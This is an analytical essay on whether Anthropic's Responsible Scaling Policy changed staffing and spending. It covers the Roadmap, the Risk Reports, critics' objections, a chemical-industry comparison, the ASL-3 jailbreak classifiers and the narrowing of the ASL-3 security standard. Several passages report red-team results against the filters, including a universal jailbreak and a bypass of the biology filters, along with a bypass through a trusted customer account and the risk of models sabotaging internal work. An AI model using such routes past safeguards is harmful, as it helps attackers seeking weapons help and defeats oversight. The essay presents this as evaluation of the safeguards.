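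Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists the company's plans and its recommendations for the industry in two columns of a table. The two differ most clearly at the threshold for automated AI research, where Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a leading state, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. Anthropic expects this to require security of roughly RAND's SL4. The controls should also restrict the company's own staff, including the chief executive.

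Anthropic's plan for itself at the same threshold is mostly a list of projects. The company plans to complete ambitious security research, keep central records of its AI development and use AI to search them for problems, test its models' behaviour systematically, and improve its methods of finding jailbreaks. A manager can give each project an owner and a date. But the industry column describes how safe models should be, and Anthropic could complete every project in its own column without making its models that safe.

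Anthropic kept some firm promises. It said it would maintain or improve ASL-3 protections for models that need them, whatever its rivals did. It replaced the implied commitment to pause alone with a promise to delay in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those at the threshold for automated AI research. The first is when Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained. In that case, Anthropic would delay until its own safeguards were at least as good as theirs. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause in any other circumstances if it thought it should.

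Writing for GovAI, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund pointed out that this reverses the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from a high standard and could lower it if competitors did less. Now it starts from a lower standard and adopts the stronger safeguards only if others do so or it has a clear lead. This matters a lot to a security team asking for staff, which can no longer argue that the next model will need SL4 security, only that Anthropic thinks everyone ought to have it.

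### Having to explain a change

Anthropic based the Risk Reports on a document Karnofsky worked on in May 2025, which explained to the board and the public why the company believed it had met the ASL-3 standard. He says gathering the information in one place showed staff where their defences were weakest. The document also affected discussions about exempting a customer from the filters or changing how the filters worked, though he seems not to have planned this. Someone would often point out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in its next update. Karnofsky liked this because it discouraged changes that would increase risk but still allowed them when there was a good reason.

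Version 3.0 made this a regular duty. Anthropic promised to keep its safeguards in line with the latest Risk Report, or to track and report any noteworthy departure, even a temporary one. In each report, the company must also list changes to the Roadmap and any goals it missed. It must cover every public model, and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks than the public ones, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. If it partly argues that its rivals' models are just as risky, it must describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

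The effect probably depends on who reads the explanation. A product manager has little to fear from a paragraph that nobody outside the company notices, or that Anthropic removes from the public version. Under version 3.0, Anthropic had to commission a full outside review only if a report covered highly capable models and left out so much that readers couldn't judge its conclusions. Employees who see the unredacted report provide a more regular check, since they would know if a safeguard had quietly become weaker.

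Karnofsky also expects the reports to be more honest than assessments under the old policy. Anthropic can now state that a risk is high without triggering a pause, so its staff have less reason to avoid that conclusion. Williams and Freund, however, think a pause would have attracted attention and might have pushed governments and other companies to act. They expect much less effect from a report that admits unacceptable risk and defends going ahead.

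### The Roadmap and the cost of missing a goal

Anthropic designed the Roadmap in version 3.0 to put pressure on its own staff. It expected the work to require coordination between departments and "sacrifices" from some of them, and to conflict at times with commercial priorities. All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the Roadmap without redactions. Anthropic may change the goals, but it promised to try not to make them less ambitious simply because it had failed to reach them.

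Karnofsky says the team spent a lot of time choosing the goals. For each one, they asked who would need to be involved and whether those people thought it was possible. They also tried to imagine regretting the promise because they had found a better use for the effort. These checks cover whether a goal is achievable and robustly beneficial, but not whether it is ambitious.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the original wording of five goals from February 2026 that the company has since completed, replaced or retired. For most of them, the company had stated how confident it was of success.

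| Goal set in February 2026 | Target date | Anthropic's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | High |
| Write an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve safeguards | 1 April 2026 | High |
| Develop and share policy proposals for managing AI risks across the industry | 1 July 2026 | None stated |
| Check Claude's training and behaviour against its constitution, a public statement of the principles it should follow | 1 October 2026 | High for some parts, moderate for others |
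| Find jailbreaks at least as well as all the bug bounty participants together | 1 January 2027 | Moderate |

The October 2026 Roadmap also has longer-term goals. By January 2027 Anthropic wants to have a system that can investigate suspected cyber attacks by its users with little or no human help, and to have moved towards comprehensive monitoring of its own AI development. By July 2027 it aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements.

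If Anthropic misses one of these goals, it doesn't have to delay a model. Karnofsky expects the company to be embarrassed, its leaders to be annoyed, and the people responsible to see the effect in their performance reviews. He concedes that this is a weaker threat than having to stop training, but thinks more specific and realistic goals may make up for it, just as a runner goes faster trying to beat a personal record than the world record. People inside Anthropic have debated whether he is right, and he said he couldn't be confident.

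Suppose the invented company in the staffing example picks a useful part of its huge security project that takes 120 engineer-months, and publicly promises to finish it by month 6. Ten engineers would finish six months late, while twenty would finish on time for an extra $2.5 million. No sales depend on the date, so the company will hire the extra ten only if its leaders would pay at least $2.5 million to avoid the embarrassment of missing a public goal. That is a small sum for a company with billions in revenue, but it would be harder to justify if few outsiders noticed whether the company met its goals, or if its leaders could change the date without much criticism.

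Karnofsky thinks the Roadmap could not have worked alongside the old requirements, because teams would have had two conflicting lists. A security engineer would not have known whether to spend the year on improvements she could finish or on protection from state-backed hackers. Anthropic could have told staff to follow the Roadmap and ignore the safeguards in the old RSP, but he thinks this would have lost much of the benefit of keeping that policy.

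### Who decides what is ambitious

A company that promises to set achievable goals can choose easy ones. Anthropic was highly confident of reaching the two Roadmap goals that fell due first. It had set them about six weeks before the deadline, and they required only a report and a start on some research. Goals like these can lead a company to schedule a task, but they are unlikely to make it recruit. The jailbreak goal was harder. Anthropic had a technical plan for it, but warned that it was a research problem and that progress might be hard to predict.

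In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models. He wrote that the company promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. Williams and Freund similarly complained that Anthropic chooses the Roadmap's goals and judges its own progress.

Karnofsky replies that no policy can force a careless company to set good goals. He thinks people don't yet understand AI risks well enough to write detailed rules that would improve a company where nobody cared about safety, and that trying would produce the rigid commitments he wants to avoid. He says outsiders should instead compare the Roadmaps and Risk Reports that companies publish. If Anthropic's are good and its rivals adopt the same format, he expects the rivals to face pressure to match them, though he says how much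 will depend on how worried people are about AI.

This is a reasonable answer, but it doesn't help much while there is little to compare Anthropic's Roadmap with. Readers can also use the confidence ratings as a check. A company should sometimes miss goals that it is only moderately confident of reaching, so if Anthropic met all such goals year after year, readers could suspect that it was aiming low. With so few goals, they will need years of results to learn much this way.

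Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first, mainly because it dropped the pause commitment, but became more positive as they studied it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and preferred that it admit this openly rather than make a promise it wouldn't keep. They also thought the Roadmap made it easier to judge whether the company's plans were realistic, because the old policy had never explained how Anthropic would reach ASL-4.

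They still thought Anthropic could have promised more with little downside. One of their suggestions for GovAI was a minimum level of staffing or investment for the Roadmap's goals. Version 3.0 makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources", but it doesn't set an amount. A published minimum would protect a safety team when a product team wanted its engineers, and give outsiders a number to ask about. Karnofsky's general worry about fixed commitments would apply here too, because a team might have to keep people on a project after they became more useful elsewhere. Anthropic could reduce that problem by setting one minimum for all the goals together. It would also have to define which jobs counted, because otherwise it could meet the minimum by relabelling existing staff.

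## The case that a published policy changes little by itself

A minimum level of staffing would protect a safety team only for as long as Anthropic left it in the policy. Sceptics raise this problem about every part of a safety framework, because the executives who approve the policy also set the budgets and can change both. They will probably pay for a safeguard they care about even without a policy, and they can remove it from the policy if they stop caring. An outsider who sees a strict policy and a large security team at the same company may think the policy produced the team, when the leaders' worries produced both.

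### A promise the company can rewrite

The critic Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees saying that the RSP bound the company to a mast. Mowshowitz reproduces a public exchange that Habryka offered as an example. Someone had complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, answered that the conditions were very clear and appeared in bold on the second page, and that the person complaining evidently hadn't read them.

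After Anthropic dropped the pause commitment, Hubinger said he had only described where the lines were in the text, and had not claimed that they would never move. One reply in the comments on *responsible scaling policy v3*, apparently also by Habryka, compared this to a website that tells a worried user it has committed never to share private messages, then a week later changes its privacy policy, shares them, and explains that it had only been describing the old version. The commenter thought the RSP had left out the most important condition, which was whether Anthropic's leaders would think a pause was a good idea when the time came.

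This argument holds even if everyone acts in good faith. Habryka thought the old RSP was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, though he still wanted people to hold the company accountable for breaking a promise. But if the decision depends on leaders' judgement at the time, a manager planning next year's hiring has to guess what her executives will want, much as she would without a policy.

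Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, conceded much of this in an exchange that Mowshowitz quotes. He said no version of the RSP was particularly clear about what a "commitment" was or what breaking one would mean. He also thought he and others at Anthropic had shown poor judgement in 2023 and 2024 by making the commitments sound so firm. He said early discussion of a replacement was widely accessible to staff from January 2025. Karnofsky thinks the ASL-4 work lost its urgency because the goals were out of reach, but some employees may also have guessed that the company would drop the requirement before meeting it.

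By the time it launched Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had already dropped a smaller promise from its policy, to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. The company said a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. It did not mention the removal in its main list of changes, but discussed it in a marked-up copy of the policy linked from the same page.

Within weeks of the first RSP, *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023) argued that the framework lacked basic parts of risk management, understated the danger, and let companies oversell and underdeliver. It urged developers to build on established risk management and to call their documents "voluntary safety commitments". The charge of overselling matters for budgets because a company gets praise when it publishes a policy but pays for most of the safeguards later. If it mainly wanted the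 praise, it has little reason to fund them fully.

Habryka also doubted that the requirements could stop Anthropic when it wanted to continue, because he saw the ASL-3 security standard as a checklist that the company could complete whenever it chose, at some cost. Hubinger thought there was a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force a pause, and Habryka made a prediction market on the question. By April 2026 it stood at about 0%. This is good evidence that the RSP was unlikely to force a pause, but poor evidence about its effect on hiring. A requirement may never stop a launch because it makes the company finish the checklist in time, which is what Amodei and Joseph say happened.

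Karnofsky agrees with the sceptics about companies that don't care about the risks. If such a company makes a commitment just to improve its image, he expects it to have little or no effect and the company to drop it once it becomes expensive. He thinks RSPs get most of their effect from employees who take them seriously, although outside pressure can lead an indifferent company to hire some. The disagreement is therefore mostly about companies like Anthropic, where many people already care about the risks. Karnofsky argues that these people are busy and have different priorities, so without a shared goal too few of them would have worked on the jailbreak filters.

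### What it costs to change a policy

Karnofsky rejects the idea that Anthropic can revise the RSP whenever it likes. He began pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025, and the revision took a year of hard work. He wants future revisions to meet some resistance, though less than this one did. I.M.J. McInnis was not reassured, replying that Karnofsky had only said the commitments were inconvenient to revise and should be easier to revise.

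A rule that the company can revise may still justify hiring, but only if revising it is expensive enough. In the example from the earlier sections, the invented company spent $2.5 million on ten more engineers to remove a one-in-four chance of a six-month delay costing $300 million. Suppose it could also rewrite its rule on the day the model reached the threshold, and the only consequences were embarrassment, lost recruits and the use of executives' time. It would do this whenever the rewrite cost less than the delay. If a rewrite costs $1 million, the expected loss without the extra engineers is only $250,000, so they aren't worth hiring. At $10 million the company breaks even, and at $100 million the expected loss is $25 million, ten times the cost of the engineers.

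How long a revision takes also matters. If a company needs a year to change its rule, it can escape a delay of several years by doing so, but it has to hire to avoid a delay of six months. The friction Karnofsky describes could therefore have protected the work on ASL-3 while doing little for ASL-4. Even this protection had gaps, since Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month it activated ASL-3.

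The main penalty for breaking a published commitment is probably embarrassment. Mowshowitz says the old RSP was supposed to work by making people angry when commitments were broken, and he objects to Karnofsky treating that anger as a reason to make fewer commitments. Karnofsky would like people to judge each change on its merits, without assuming that loosening a commitment is bad. That would make it easier to correct a mistake, but also easier to drop a good safeguard.

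The damage that a missed goal does to Anthropic's reputation may already be shrinking. Habryka has asked Anthropic's employees to stop saying the company is "committed" to things and to say instead that it intends to do them. If they take his advice, a missed Roadmap goal will look like a plan that didn't work out, which is less embarrassing than a broken promise. Some readers have also stopped believing Anthropic's promises, so another broken one would hardly lower their opinion of it.

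### Policies on paper and policies in practice

In 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal rules and departments because outsiders see them as signs of a well-run organisation, whether or not they help with the work. When the rules get in the way, the organisation keeps displaying them, lets its staff work as before, and avoids looking too closely at the difference. They called this gap between policy and practice decoupling. It can happen without any intent to deceive, when busy people put off the inconvenient parts of a policy.

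In 2012 Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell gave separate names to the two forms of decoupling. Policy–practice decoupling is when an organisation doesn't carry out its policy, and means–ends decoupling is when it does but the work has little connection to the intended result.

Policy–practice decoupling, where an organization adopts a policy without changing what it does, could happen at an AI company. Suppose a framework requires a senior safety officer to approve every release. The company appoints one but gives her no staff, and she receives a 200-page file the evening before each launch. She signs every time, and the launches go ahead as they would have without her.

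In a hypothetical case of means–ends decoupling, another company promises 1,000 hours of expert attacks on its filters before each release. It hires the testers, pays for every hour and publishes a log. The testers spend all their time trying to trick the model in conversation, but the real attackers use the account of a trusted customer whose requests don't pass through the filters.

The company with the powerless officer has spent only one salary. The company with the testers has moved substantial money and staff because of its framework. Its customers are no safer, but it is evidence against the claim that policies don't affect resources. Sceptics sometimes confuse that claim with the separate complaint that policies don't improve safety. The officer can also mislead outsiders more easily, because a name on an organisation chart is easy to provide and easy to see.

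Habryka argues that Anthropic's jailbreak filters, which Karnofsky counts as a partial success, are a small obstacle for someone who is serious about building a biological weapon. In the comments on *responsible scaling policy v3*, he estimated that about ten hours of effort could jailbreak basically any model, though he admitted that he had spent only about five hours thinking about it. Others pointed out that his example involved a chemical weapon, which Anthropic had said the filters did not yet cover. The people behind that test then said they had later got past the biology filters too, with something like 40 hours of work, and that a fix had since blocked their method. Neither figure shows that the RSP failed to move resources, since everyone in the argument accepts that Anthropic built the filters.

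### The chemical industry's voluntary code

Other industries have tried voluntary codes for much longer, and researchers have measured some of the results. For example, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US chemical trade group, started a programme called Responsible Care in 1989. The industry's reputation had collapsed after accidents such as the one at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices.

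*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the members became cleaner. It used data on 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from the US government's public inventory of toxic emissions for 1987 to 1996. There were only 130 members in 1990 and 160 by 1996, but they were large firms and owned about a third of the plants.

King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by toxicity, based on the size of accidental spill that requires emergency action. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Because large plants emit more than small ones, they then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of industry, and measured how far the real figure was above or below the prediction.

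Firms that polluted more than expected for their size and branch were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference stopped being statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, partly because few firms joined or left in those years. They were therefore cautious about claiming that Responsible Care had slowed its members' improvement, but they found no evidence that it had sped it up.

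Over the same years the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Without a comparison with non-members, an observer would probably have wrongly credited the voluntary code for the members' cleaner plants. Surprisingly, the non-members improved faster after 1990, while the members carried on at about their old rate. One explanation King and Lenox offer is that the programme drew attention to the firms outside it. An AI company's framework might likewise change its rivals more than it changes the company itself.

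The study has weaknesses. Its models explain only a small part of the variation in how fast firms improved, and members may have looked dirtier at first because they reported their emissions more carefully. It doesn't cover worker accidents or emergency planning, where the codes may have done more good.

Still, it is awkward for Karnofsky, because the association also relied on reputation and shame, which it believed were its best means of putting pressure on firms. It held thousands of meetings a year where leading firms could identify the laggards. Each firm graded its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had never expelled a firm for falling short.

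Karnofsky could answer that Responsible Care set poor goals. Its pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but named no amount, and King and Lenox note that a firm could have complied by using less paper in its offices. A dated goal with a clear test of completion is harder to meet with so minor a change. Anthropic also publishes its Roadmap under its own name, whereas a chemical firm could hide among more than a hundred other members. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen", because membership made careful and careless firms look alike. As more AI developers publish frameworks, outsiders can learn less about how careful a company is from the fact that it has one.

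### Inspectors and penalties

King and Lenox contrast the chemical programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the US nuclear industry regulates itself. They report that Joseph Rees, in a 1994 book on the institute, concluded that it had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. Outsiders had a much larger part in the nuclear programme than in the chemical one. Rees called the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice passed its assessment of a member to the commission, which could then carry out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

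The nuclear industry also had fewer companies, and regulation had reduced the competition between them, so it is unclear from the two cases how much of the difference came from the commission. King and Lenox suggest that a voluntary code may need penalties from "informed outsiders". An inspector from outside the industry has less reason to be lenient, but must know enough to tell whether a firm is really doing the work. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, written for the Tuck School of Business, King adds that the more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance and have ways to adjust their rules as circumstances change. The ability to revise a code is therefore not a flaw in itself.

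Responsible Care later moved in this direction. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that a defender of the programme responded to King and Lenox's findings by saying it had replaced its old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification.

AI companies have only parts of such a system. Karnofsky says Anthropic wants regular outside reviews of its Risk Reports but was reluctant to promise them early, because a reviewer would see very sensitive information and the company would have little recourse if the review was unfair. He also says impartial reviewers are hard to find, because many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing.

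The penalties are weak in a different way, because developers write the rules they can be punished for breaking. As a commenter on his post pointed out, the laws in California and New York also require developers to follow the frameworks they publish. But if a regulator can punish a company for breaking its own rules, the company has a reason to leave demanding rules out of its framework. The nuclear commission, by contrast, could order a shutdown regardless of what an operator had promised.

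### Evidence that would separate the views

Almost everyone in this debate would expect a company that worries about AI risk to have both a framework and a large safety team, so finding both is only weak evidence that one led to the other. People on each side differ on when they expect the resources to arrive, and on what they expect to happen when the policy conflicts with what leaders want.

| What to look for | If launch requirements move resources | If public goals move resources | If the policy changes little |
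|---|---|---|---|
| When spending on a safeguard rises | As models approach the threshold | After the company announces the goal | When leaders, customers or regulators become worried |
| A similar company with no framework | Spends less | Spends less | Spends about the same |
| The company drops a launch requirement but keeps a public goal | The work loses staff or priority | The work continues | The work continues if leaders still want it |
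| Leaders come to dislike a safeguard they have promised | They pay for it to avoid a delay | They pay for it to avoid embarrassment | They neglect it or rewrite the policy |

The last row would be the most informative, because it is the only one in which the leaders' own wishes can't explain the spending. It is also the hardest case for outsiders to observe, since companies have little reason to announce that they spent money reluctantly. A study like King and Lenox's would need many companies, some without frameworks, and a public record of what each one spent. No such record exists for AI developers, which also makes it hard to check large pledges such as OpenAI's 2023 promise of computing power for safety research.

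Internal documents from even a single company could help show whether a policy has an effect. If a security team was refused ten engineers before the policy existed, then asked again citing the policy and got them, that would be good evidence that it does, unless something else had also changed, such as a break-in or a large new investment. If managers regularly turned down requests that cited the policy and nobody senior overruled them, that would be equally good evidence for the sceptics' explanation. An outside reviewer with access to old budget requests could look for both patterns.

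## Whether the policy caused the work: Anthropic's preparation for ASL-3

Anthropic's preparation for ASL-3 left a fairly long public record, although no outsider has seen the company's old budget requests. The work ran from September 2023, when the first RSP took effect, to 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 for it. During those 20 months the company expanded its security programme and built filters against jailbreaks. It is harder to establish whether Anthropic would have done less, or started later, without the policy, because most of the evidence comes from people who wrote the RSP or carried it out.

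### Staff and teams in May 2024

Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) dates from eight months into the work and is the fullest account of how the company organised it. Around 8% of employees then worked in "security-adjacent areas", which Anthropic called a surge of effort. Joseph gave 80,000 Hours the same figure that month. Anthropic also wrote that the RSP had helped frame discussions about headcount and project timelines, and that the security team had found the policy's security targets especially useful for setting priorities and motivating changes.

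The 8% figure doesn't show how much the RSP added, because Anthropic gave no figure from before September 2023. It didn't give its total headcount either, and 8% of a company of 500 is only 40 people. "Security-adjacent" is also broad enough to include people whose jobs hadn't changed. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), Anthropic said it expected ASL-3 security to need roughly 5–10% of employees. Its share was already within that range a year before it activated the standard, and would have stayed there even if cut by a third.

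Later figures measure different things. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports revenue of $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and revenue per employee of $6.6 million over the latest 12 months. These figures imply an average staff of more than 5,000. If 8% worked on security, that would be over 400 people. In November 2026, Amodei moved about a hundred additional employees to safety projects. They would be about 2% of the company, though Mathur notes that they included some senior technical leaders.

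The RSP is easier to connect with the organisation chart. By May 2024 Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Team to coordinate the many separate projects. It also had an Alignment Stress Testing team, which looked for faults in the tests, the policy and the way the company was carrying it out. When Anthropic tested Claude 3 Opus, for example, the stress testing team commented on whether the testers had failed to bring out everything the model could do. Anthropic shared the comments with its board and summarised them for the US Department of Commerce.

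All employees received the test reports and a quarterly update on progress towards future safeguards. Anyone could report a breach of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. In version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic promised to protect people who reported breaches from retaliation and to provide a way to take complaints about the officer to the board. In early 2026 Anthropic added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might break the rules.

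Hardly any company would set up a Responsible Scaling Team without a responsible scaling policy, so the team is a clear internal effect of the policy. The effect is probably small, because such a team mostly runs the policy. The engineers who secure systems and build filters cost far more, and Anthropic had other reasons to want them.

### The filters against jailbreaks

Karnofsky gives the RSP more credit for the jailbreak filters than for anything else. He says researchers prioritised Constitutional Classifiers, the system behind the filters, largely because the policy pressured the company to make its models hard to jailbreak. Under the ASL-3 deployment standard of spring 2025, Anthropic had to show that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help from the model. Training Claude to refuse was not enough to show this, because people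 kept finding ways to talk models out of refusing.

To build the filters, researchers first write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow and what to block. It might allow a recipe for mustard but block one for mustard gas. A language model then writes many example requests and answers for each category, translates them into other languages, and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers use these examples to train one classifier to check users' requests and another to check Claude's answers. If they learn of a new danger, they can edit the list and generate new examples without waiting to collect real ones.

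The researchers worried mainly about universal jailbreaks, single methods that get a model to answer almost any forbidden question. Making a weapon takes many steps, so a novice who had to invent a new jailbreak for each question would probably give up or make mistakes.

Anthropic published its first results in early 2025, in a paper called *Constitutional Classifiers*. It had offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got a prototype to answer ten forbidden questions in detail. About 180 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours on it over two months, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused so many harmless requests that Anthropic could not have sold it.

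The researchers then built a less strict version and tried 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks on it. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. The paper's most impressive figure, the 3,000 hours of human attacks, therefore applies to the earlier version, which customers would not have accepted. In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack the less strict version for about a week. Four people got through all eight levels, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

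The 23.7% increase in computing could have been expensive. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025 at $2.33 billion. If a quarter of that went on answering users, and every answer needed the extra computing, the classifiers would have added about $140 million in six months. That would pay roughly 550 engineers over the same period, at the $500,000 a year assumed in the staffing example. The real cost was much lower, because ASL-3 covered only Claude Opus 4 and began in late May. Still, anyone counting only security staff could easily miss the most expensive part of a safeguard.

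Anthropic kept working on the filters after it had met the launch requirement. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, from January 2026, describes a new version in which a classifier that needs little computing power screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more demanding classifier. The paper reports that the system refused 0.05% of real traffic and needed a fortieth of the computing power of a simpler design used for comparison. It also reports strong protection against universal jailbreaks in 1,700 hours of attacks. Commercial motives could explain much of this later work, since cheaper and more accurate filters save Anthropic money and annoy fewer customers, but they explain less well why it accepted the expensive first version.

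### Six jobs outside the research team

Other departments have to build even a good research classifier into the product before it can protect anyone. Karnofsky lists six kinds of work this required at Anthropic, and the table shows that four of them match something in the deployment standard. The last column gives a likely source of resistance, which is inferred and not part of Karnofsky's account.

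| Work | Matching requirement in the ASL-3 deployment standard | Why people might resist |
|---|---|---|
| Building the classifiers into the live service | Several layers of defence | Engineers have new features to finish |
| Keeping the service smooth and cheap with strong classifiers running | None | Weaker classifiers would cost less |
| Changing the service as the classifiers change | Prompt repair of new jailbreaks | The same engineers have to return to finished work |
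| Dealing with customers whose harmless requests the filters block | None | Sales staff would like looser filters |
| Deciding which customers can have exemptions | Criteria for trusted users, with other controls in place of the filters | A large customer may threaten to leave |
| Getting partners that offer Claude on their own platforms to run the same classifiers | The same standard on other companies' systems | Partners have their own priorities |

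The Responsible Scaling Officer coordinated this work. Since October 2024 the officer had been Jared Kaplan, a co-founder senior enough to settle arguments between departments. Karnofsky says that teams brought the officer into the many decisions that might weaken the filters, and that the officer met regularly with people from different departments. Karnofsky advised the officer, and teams asked him what they had to do to meet the ASL-3 commitments. Under the policy, the officer also interpreted its unclear passages and could approve or refuse the release of a model.

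This is the best evidence that the RSP achieved something the company's good intentions alone would not have. A few researchers who cared about biological weapons could have built the classifiers, but they could not have made a cloud partner install them or stopped a sales team from promising an exemption. Karnofsky is unsure, though, whether protection on these few topics was worth the effort.

The match between the jobs and the standard is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic wrote the standard while it was planning the work. Its May 2024 account already describes classifiers at several stages of a conversation and protection for the versions of Claude sold through Google's and Amazon's clouds. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the detailed list of ASL-3 safeguards with more general requirements and published its plans for meeting them on the same day. Some of the requirements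 may record what staff had already decided to do.

### Other reasons to do the work

Claude's weights became much more valuable during the preparation. Mint gives Anthropic's 2023 revenue as $41 million, and the Indian Express gives $1.16 billion for the first half of 2025, more than fifty times the 2023 rate. A company with that much revenue to lose will spend more on protecting the weights. In May 2024 Anthropic expected the security share of its staff to grow "as models become more economically valuable to attackers", and did not mention capability thresholds in that prediction.

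The company gave investors a similar reason in 2026. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, Anthropic said in its share-offering prospectus that it had delayed training a new model to better protect its model weights and intellectual property from theft. A thief can sell stolen weights to a rival or a terrorist, so most defences that keep the weights from one also keep them from the other.

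Anthropic had also promised to protect its weights before it had an RSP. In July 2023 it joined other developers in making voluntary commitments to the White House, which included spending on cybersecurity and on safeguards against theft by insiders. Anthropic later described the RSP as helping to satisfy those commitments. Without the RSP, the company would still have had a public commitment to protect its weights, but it would have been less detailed and not tied to a launch.

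Anthropic's growth would also have led it to hire security staff. Large customers often ask a supplier for security audits before signing a contract, and in the year to September 2025 more than 950 customers each paid Anthropic at least $100,000. Measuring security staff as a percentage of all employees adjusts for the company's size, but not for a young company adopting the security practices of a large supplier.

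None of this explains the jailbreak filters very well. The filters protect the possible victims of a weapon, while Anthropic pays for the computing power and handles complaints from customers whose work they interrupt. Anthropic might have built them to avoid a scandal or a lawsuit, but if it only wanted to show it had tried, a weaker and cheaper filter would probably have been enough.

The founders' beliefs could explain both the filters and the policy. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's legal purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity, and people who join such a company often care about the risks already. Anthropic also said in 2024 that staff accepted the rule requiring a colleague's approval for access to the weights partly because they already reviewed each other's work. So it is quite possible that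 Anthropic's leaders would have ordered strong filters without the policy. Karnofsky responds that busy staff would still have needed a shared goal.

### When other developers added filters

OpenAI put a similar safeguard into use five weeks before Anthropic activated ASL-3. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025, it had a monitoring model check requests about biological and chemical threats and block dangerous ones. In July it went further with ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High in biology. In August xAI described filters for biological and chemical requests in its model card for Grok 4.

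These dates make it hard to argue that only the RSP could have produced such filters. Several developers had models that were becoming useful to a novice weapon-maker at about the same time, and each responded within a few months. The comparison doesn't count against safety frameworks in general, because OpenAI had one that named biological threats, and xAI had published at least a draft. Karnofsky's claim is about how hard each company's filters were to beat, which can't be judged from the dates, since companies that installed filters at the same time may have put very different amounts of work into them.

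A developer with comparable models and no framework would be a better comparison. But by early 2025, the leading American developers that kept their weights private had all published a framework or a draft. Companies that release their weights are a poor comparison because anyone who downloads a model can run it without the developer's classifiers. Anthropic noted in version 2.2 of its policy that releasing weights might make its ASL-3 tests difficult or impossible to pass.

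### The change to the security standard

Anthropic changed the definition of ASL-3 security on 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated the standard and just over six weeks after the previous revision. Both versions list "internal employees" among the people who must not be able to steal the weights, but they differ in a footnote to those words.

| | Version 2.1 (31 March 2025) | Version 2.2 (14 May 2025) |
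|---|---|---|
| Insider risk that Anthropic promised to reduce | "Most insider risk" | "Basic insider risk" |
| Insiders left out of the standard | Highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | All sophisticated insiders, and all insiders working for a state |
| What makes an insider sophisticated | No definition | Lasting access to the systems that process the weights, or the ability to request temporary access |
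| Share of staff expected to work on security | 5–10% | 5–10% |

The definition of "sophisticated" matters more than the change from "most" to "basic". In version 2.2, Anthropic defined the word by a thief's access rather than skill. Suppose an engineer who trains models clumsily copies the weights and sells them to a criminal gang. Version 2.1 required the company to protect itself against her because she wasn't working for a state, but version 2.2 didn't, because she could get into the systems that held the weights. The standard still covered employees without that access, such as most of the sales staff.

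The policy also still covered outsiders who broke into an employee's computer. In May 2024 Anthropic had treated compromised employee devices as its greatest security risk, and many of the controls it was building against this, such as temporary access with a colleague's approval, also make theft by employees harder. The earlier work was therefore still useful after the new footnote, but Anthropic no longer had to show that it was good enough to stop an employee with access.

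Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's list of changes. At the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, it was worried about large numbers of people getting an unfiltered model, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft. Relatively few employees might be capable of stealing the weights, so they added little to the risk. At the lower threshold for automated AI research, the danger came mostly from models sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't require stolen weights.

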